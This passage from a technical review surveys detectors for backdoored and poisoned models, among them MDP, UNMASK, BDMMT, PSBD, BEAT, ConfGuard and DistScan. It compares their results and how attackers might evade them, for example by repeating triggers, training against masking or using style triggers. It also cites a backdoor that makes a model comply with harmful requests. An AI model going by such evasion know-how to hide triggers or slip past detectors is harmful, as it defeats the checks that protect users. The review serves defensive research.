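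This also suggests that an attacker could evade MDP by repeating the trigger. The study did not test this, because every text had only one trigger. If a text contained three copies of "mb" and any one of them could activate the backdoor, a 20% mask would hide all three in fewer than one in 100 masked versions, so the text would look stable. MDP also needs 51 model runs per input, compared with RAP's two.

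### Probability variance instead of the full distribution

Masking alone does not explain MDP's low error rates. Xi and colleagues replaced the anchor comparison with a simpler score, the variation in the predicted label's probability across masked copies. The table gives the FAR on SST-2, in percent, with the FRR still close to 5%.

| Attack | Full distribution and anchors | Predicted label's probability |
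| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet, rare word | 1.8 | 24.9 |
| BadNet, sentence | 3.5 | 58.4 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 4.8 | 55.5 |
| Embedding Poisoning | 0.7 | 47.8 |
| SOS | 0.0 | 73.3 |

Over all 25 tests, the average FAR rose from 5% to 55%, slightly worse than RAP's 49%. An SST-2 text has about 16 words, and a clean one may contain only one word of opinion. Hiding that word can change the label's probability as much as hiding a trigger. Xi and colleagues conclude that the label's probability misses much of the change in the model's output. But their test removes the full vocabulary and the anchors together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

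The prompt also matters. MDP can train the prompt's vectors so that clean examples give similar distributions with and without masking. With prompts made of real words, which limit this training, its average FAR was 21%. The number of anchors had a smaller effect. When Xi and colleagues varied it from 4 to 64 per class, more anchors lowered the FAR, but 16 were often enough.

MDP's FRRs were between 4.4% and 5.4% in 22 of the 25 tests. This is puzzling, because a threshold based on so few texts should often miss the 5% target by several points, as RAP's did. Xi and colleagues may have calibrated MDP on more texts, which would make the comparison of FARs uneven. MDP's AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was at least 0.95 in every test.

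### The attacker's trade-off

Xi and colleagues also prove that an attacker cannot make a trigger both very effective and invisible to a simplified version of MDP. This version hides exactly one of a text's $n$ words and uses one anchor. The main assumption is that the trigger alone decides the label. If the mask hides any other word, the probability of the attacker's label is at least $\kappa^+>\tfrac12$, and if it hides the trigger, the probability is at most $\kappa^-<\tfrac12$. To stay below the detection threshold $\gamma$, the attacker needs

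$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}\,\big|h(\kappa^+)-h(\kappa^-)\big|\;\le\;\gamma$$

where $h(p)$ is the distance between an output with probability $p$ and the anchor. The left side is the smallest possible standard deviation of a score that takes one value in $n-1$ masked copies and another in the remaining copy.

Suppose that a message has 16 words, that $\kappa^-=0.1$, and that the anchor is a clean spam message with a probability of 0.05. The left side is 0.92 if the trigger keeps the probability at 0.95, and 0.39 if the trigger keeps it at only 0.60. At 0.5, where the attack barely works, the left side is still 0.28, so any threshold below 0.28 catches every working trigger. The defender can set such a low threshold only if clean texts vary even less.

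The proof doesn't cover the random 20% masks or the rank correlation that MDP uses, but one experiment supports its conclusion. In it, an attacker who knew about MDP trained the model to vary less under masking. Xi and colleagues report that MDP then missed 13.8% of triggered texts on SST-2 and 9.9% on MR, while the attack succeeded on only 83% and 86%. They tried only one weight for this training goal, so a better-tuned attack might be more effective.

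The main assumption is least plausible when the trigger is spread across the text. When the trigger was a writing style, MDP missed 24.3% of poisoned inputs on SST-2 and 31.3% on MR, because masking a few words leaves most of the style in place.

### Masking one word at a time

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, apply masking to models that write an answer by filling in many blanks in parallel. Their detector, UNMASK, hides each word of the prompt in turn and measures how far the model's first predictions for the answer move. Hiding an important ordinary word also moves them, so UNMASK multiplies the shift by a second score,

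$$\frac{m}{m+c}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives the hidden word when it sees the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability when it sees only blanks. In "write a function that sorts a list", the context makes "sorts" fairly likely. If $c=0.05$ and $m=0.0001$, the score is 0.002, and the word's large influence hardly counts. A trigger that does not fit its context might have $c=0.00001$ and $m=0.001$, which gives 0.99.

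In 40 combinations of models and attacks, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at an FRR of 5%, compared with 54.8% for the best of the older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted. It also caught the multi-word triggers they tried. When they trained a backdoored model to react less to the removal of its trigger, the attack success rate fell substantially, much as expected from the trade-off for MDP.

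## Shift tests that change the model or read other outputs

RAP and MDP disturb the text. A defender can instead disturb the model, keep the text intact and check whether the model's answer stays the same. This avoids adding words that might damage a trigger. Other tests deal with outputs that are not a single label, such as a summary or a picture, so they need to measure something other than a label's probability.

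### BDMMT: comparing a model with damaged copies

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, make 100 slightly damaged copies of a BERT classifier, called mutants, and measure how far their predictions differ from the undamaged model's. They argue that a backdoor depends on a few neurons, which random damage will usually miss. A clean text's label depends on many more, so damage changes its probability more often. For a text $x$, a model $m$ and its mutant $m'_i$, the change is

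$$\big|\,p(x;m)-p(x;m'_i)\,\big|$$

This measure counts rises as well as falls in probability, unlike RAP's probability drop. Suppose a spam filter gives a clean message a probability of 0.95, and three mutants give it 0.80, 0.99 and 0.60. The changes of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.35 add up to 0.54. If a triggered message starts at 0.99 and the mutants give it 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, the total is 0.03. In a trial with 100 clean and 100 triggered IMDB reviews, Wei and colleagues found that a simple threshold on these totals could separate the two groups.

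The full method replaces the total with a small neural network that reads all 100 changes. This network has to learn from examples of triggered texts, so the defender plants extra backdoors to produce them:

1. The defender invents three triggers of common types: look-alike characters, a sentence containing three chosen words, and a machine-generated sentence.
2. The defender retrains the suspect model three times, once with each trigger. If the model already had a backdoor, each retrained copy now has two.
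3. For each copy, the defender makes 100 mutants by altering 3% or 5% of the neurons, for instance by swapping them or reversing the sign of their output.
4. The network learns to tell texts with the defender's triggers from clean texts.
5. For a new text, the detector computes 100 changes for each of the three copies. It flags the text if the network classifies any of the three sets as triggered.

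The table gives the results in percent. RAP's threshold allowed about 5% false alarms.

| Attacker's trigger and dataset | BDMMT, triggered flagged | BDMMT, clean flagged | RAP, triggered flagged | RAP, clean flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, IMDB | 100 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 5.43 |
| Characters, Yelp | 100 | 2.05 | 0.07 | 5.00 |
| Characters, AG News | 100 | 17.70 | 99.93 | 5.04 |
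| Three words, IMDB | 89.37 | 4.25 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| Three words, Yelp | 93.35 | 4.55 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Three words, AG News | 91.95 | 9.67 | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Generated sentence, IMDB | 96.63 | 1.83 | 3.33 | 5.43 |
| Generated sentence, Yelp | 98.01 | 3.65 | 3.25 | 5.00 |
| Generated sentence, AG News | 100 | 6.52 | 5.04 | 5.04 |

RAP did better than BDMMT in one test, catching almost every AG News article with look-alike characters at a much lower false-alarm rate. Its results for word triggers look odd because the shares of triggered and clean texts it flagged agree to two decimal places on all three datasets. This is unlikely to happen by chance, even if RAP can't tell the two groups apart. An error in the test, such as scoring the same texts twice, could explain the match.

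The tests also favour BDMMT, because the defender's triggers closely resembled the attacker's. On IMDB, the attacker's trigger was a sentence containing "movie", "dinner" and "computer", and the defender's was one containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The results therefore apply to types of trigger that the defender has anticipated. When the attacker used a writing style as the trigger and the defender practised on a different style, poetry, BDMMT caught 70% to 92% of triggered texts on SST-2 but only 21% to 79% on a hate-speech dataset. RAP caught at most 27% in any style test.

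The detection rate also depends on how the model is damaged. Against word triggers on IMDB, adding random noise to the weights caught between 26% and 36% of triggered reviews, while reversing the sign of neurons' outputs caught 85% to 96%. Wei and colleagues chose the best kind of damage by testing it on the attacker's triggered reviews, which a real defender would not have, but the same choices also worked on Yelp and AG News.

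BDMMT needs far more computation than RAP. Each new text takes 303 model runs, one for each retrained copy and one for each mutant, compared with two for RAP. BDMMT also needs more data. On IMDB, the defender had 32,500 labelled reviews, compared with about 2,000 in the RAP experiments. With 32,500, the defender could probably fine-tune a trusted base model instead of using the suspect classifier.

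### PSBD: switching neurons off to find poisoned training images

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) disturbs an image classifier with dropout, which sets a random share of neuron outputs to zero. Dropout is normally used during training, but here the defender applies it when the finished model makes predictions. The method looks for poisoned images in a training set before deployment and does not check users' inputs.

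The defender trains a classifier on the suspect images and runs each image once without dropout and $k=3$ times with it. If $c$ is the class that the model predicts without dropout, the score is

$$\phi(x)=p_c(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_c^{(i)}(x)$$

where $p_c^{(i)}$ is the probability of class $c$ in the $i$-th run with dropout. This is RAP's probability drop with dropout in place of the RAP word and the predicted class in place of the protected label. A small drop again counts as suspicious. The threshold is the 25th percentile of the drops on a small clean set.

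The defender has to switch off a large enough share of neurons to disturb the model's predictions on clean images without disabling the trigger. Li and colleagues look for a share at which about 80% of the clean images change label but the suspect training images change label much less often, because the poisoned images among them tend to keep their labels. RAP's defender can't tune the strength of the perturbation this way because they have no set of inputs that is likely to include triggered ones.

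The table shows average results over seven attacks, in percent. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images in most tests and 1% or 2% in the others.

| Dataset | PSBD, poisoned flagged | PSBD, clean flagged | STRIP, poisoned flagged | STRIP, clean flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 13.6 | 68.9 | 10.7 |
| GTSRB | 95.5 | 19.2 | 61.4 | 9.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9 | 12.1 | 53.8 | 9.5 |

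PSBD's advantage was greatest for triggers that cover the whole image. On CIFAR-10, it caught every image warped by the WaNet attack, while STRIP, which lays other images over the input, caught 5%. Measuring the drop in probability also worked better than measuring how much the probability varied between dropout runs, because WaNet images sometimes varied as much as clean ones.

PSBD's false alarms may be concentrated in one class, as they may be with a universal perturbation. Li and colleagues found that dropout made the model assign most clean CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's class. Clean images already in that class, about a tenth of the dataset, would then look poisoned, which could account for much of the 13.6% false-alarm rate. If so, deleting every flagged image would leave few clean examples of the attacker's class. The paper doesn't break down the false alarms by class.

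False alarms are more tolerable here than at run time, because the defender loses training data but no user is blocked. The loss can still be large. In a test with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, PSBD found about 490 of the 500 poisoned images but also flagged roughly 9,100 clean ones.

Once the dropout rate is fixed, PSBD needs four runs per image, twice as many as RAP, and each other rate the defender tries adds three. Training the classifier takes much more computation, at 100 passes through the data. But the defender does all of this only once, while RAP needs its second run for every input that receives the protected label.

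Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model so that dropout lowers its predicted probability only slightly on every image. PSBD's selection rule raised the dropout rate from 0.7 to 0.8, and the method still caught at least 96.7% of the poisoned images. The attack was fairly mild, since it applied the extra training goal only once every 50 steps.

### What replaces the label's probability in free text

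A language model that writes free text has no protected label, and an answer can take countless forms. The closest substitute would be the probability of the answer that the model first gave. The defender would record the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, insert the RAP word $\hat t$, and calculate how much less likely the same answer has become:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})}{P(y_j\mid x+\hat t,\,y_{<j})}$$

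Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th of the answer's $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $y_{<j}$ is the tokens before it. Averaging over tokens makes long and short answers comparable. But each token also depends on the answer so far. Once an answer has begun "The capital of France is", an odd word in the prompt will hardly affect what comes next, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger, so most of the useful signal would be in the first few tokens.

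No published study appears to have tested any form of RAP on open-ended answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConfGuard* that defences designed for classifiers transfer poorly to models that give such answers. They name RAP as an example but do not test it.

Some backdoors have no fixed answer. One kind makes a model that normally refuses harmful requests comply with any of them when the trigger is present, so the answer depends on the request. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, measure refusal instead, which looks much the same for every request. Their detector, BEAT, judges individual inputs by appending each one to a fixed harmful request, the probe. The model still refuses the probe when the input is ordinary, but often complies when the input contains the trigger.

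Yi and colleagues first checked this on a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B with the probe "write a program that can hack into a secure government database". They compared the probabilities of the first output token with and without another prompt appended to the probe. Harmless prompts and harmful prompts without the trigger barely changed these probabilities, while harmful prompts with the trigger generally changed them a lot.

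Many commercial services return only text, so BEAT estimates the change from samples. It collects $K$ answers to the probe alone and $K$ answers to the probe with the input, keeps about the first ten words of each, and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. For example, suppose all ten answers to the probe alone are the same refusal, and adding the input makes eight of them compliant. If a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.7 apart, the distance is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$. BEAT flags the input if this distance exceeds the threshold.

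Unlike RAP, BEAT flags a large shift. It uses the user's input as the perturbation, so the trigger is present only in the second run. The probe must be a request that the model refuses almost every time, because otherwise the refusal rate cannot fall much.

Across eight attacks and three models, BEAT's average AUC was above 0.996. The defender can sample the answers to the probe in advance, so each new input requires $K$ short generations. The method depends on the backdoor affecting refusals. A trigger that only made the model praise a certain product would probably leave the answer to the probe unchanged.

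ConfGuard detects backdoors that have a fixed output, and it needs no perturbation. It monitors token probabilities as the model generates its answer and raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. Wang and colleagues explain that if an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model is trained on the target text 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. It then reproduces the whole target with near certainty, while ordinary answers contain points where several continuations are plausible. They report that ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered inputs with few false alarms in most tests, and it adds almost no computation. A model reciting a well-known text could presumably set off the same alarm.

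Two methods check a whole language model for backdoors by inserting or varying text. *BackFlush* (2026) relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another faster than a clean model would. The defender adds made-up triggers to prompts, pairs the prompts with malicious answers and measures the model's loss on those answers, which is low when the model gives them a high probability. A loss well below that of a clean reference model suggests a backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the tester starts with a greeting such as "How are you?" and keeps feeding the model's output back as the next prompt. This requires neither a reference model nor token probabilities. As the text drifted, the loop exposed some backdoors that repeating a fixed prompt had not.

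### Summarisers

One test for summarisers checks which sentences the summary leaves out. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies models whose training data contained distorted summaries, such as ones with the sentiment reversed. The poisoning has no trigger, so these models misbehave on ordinary documents and do not have a backdoor in the usual sense. Poisoning also makes them rely more on the opening of a document and copy more of it.

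The test judges a whole model. The defender makes small changes to a document's first three sentences, such as replacing words with synonyms or swapping letters, and records how often the summary omits those sentences. If $E$ is the omission rate for original documents and $E'$ the rate for altered ones, the model's score is

$$\frac{E'-E}{E}$$

Clean models scored 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The averages for poisoned models ranged from 8.2 to 10.9, depending on the attack and the share of poisoned data. A threshold of 7.5 separated all the clean models from all the poisoned ones. A similar score based on perplexity caught only 55% to 68% of poisoned models.

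In this test, high sensitivity suggests a backdoor. This does not contradict the robustness gap, because RAP compares triggered and clean inputs to the same model, while this test compares different models on inputs without a trigger.

The score depends on both the model's sensitivity to altered text and its original omission rate for opening sentences. If altering the text raises that rate from 5% to 50%, the model scores 9, but a rise from 12.5% to 50% gives a score of only 3. Since no rate can exceed 100%, a score of 8.2 is possible only if the model omits less than 11% of the original opening sentences. Poisoned models may therefore score highly partly because they copy the unaltered opening so reliably.

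Thota and Nilizadeh also tried three attacks designed to evade their defences. The average scores ranged from 8.1 to 9.3, still above the threshold. Even under the attack with the lowest average, the test detected every poisoned model.

### Object detectors

An object detector first generates a large set of candidate objects, then discards most of them and outputs the rest with their classes and positions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that a backdoor changes how often each class appears among the initial candidates, even in clean images. Their method, DistScan, tests a whole model without perturbing anything. It measures the distance between the class frequencies among the model's candidates and those in its training data, and treats a large distance as suspicious.

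DistScan measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose 70% of the objects in the training data are people and 30% are cars. The divergence is about 0.0003 bits for a model whose candidates are 68% people, and about 0.03 bits, roughly 90 times as much, for one whose candidates are 50% people.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks that make an object detector mislabel objects, miss them or report ones that aren't there. DistScan classified 97% of models correctly on average, but the researchers chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on those same models. The AUC, which avoids this bias, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. It averaged 0.87 on further attacks and architectures.

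The choice of clean images can affect the result more than the backdoor does. For Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, DistScan used pictures cropped to a single object. When Wang and colleagues used whole photographs instead, average accuracy on one dataset fell from 96% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The defender must also know how often each class occurred in the training data, which a dishonest supplier could misreport.

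### Image generators

Diffusion models create a picture from random noise in many steps, predicting at each step the noise still in the image. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, compare the predictions at neighbouring steps. For a prompt $c$ and a step $t$, they compute the mean squared difference

$$D_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

where $\hat\epsilon_t(c)$ is the predicted noise. With clean prompts, this difference stays within a narrow range at each step. A trigger forces the picture towards the attacker's target, which produces a jump at some point. The test judges individual prompts and perturbs nothing, and the suspicious sign is again a large shift. It uses predictions that the model makes anyway, so it needs no second run, but whoever operates the model has to share them.

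The defender calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of $D_t$ from 500 clean prompts. The detector flags a prompt if $D_t$ exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any step it checks, so checking more steps causes more false alarms. If the values of $D_t$ were independent and normally distributed over 30 steps, about 4% of clean prompts would exceed a limit of three standard deviations above the mean at least once. Wang and colleagues therefore let $k_t$ vary from 2.5, at steps where clean prompts differ most, to 6, where they differ least.

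Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion, the test classified 86% of prompts correctly on average, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was 96% for an attack that produces nearly the same picture every time and 74% for EvilEdit, which in one example makes the model draw a zebra when the prompt mentions a "beautiful dog". EvilEdit's target usually takes up only part of the picture, and the rest develops much as it would without the trigger.
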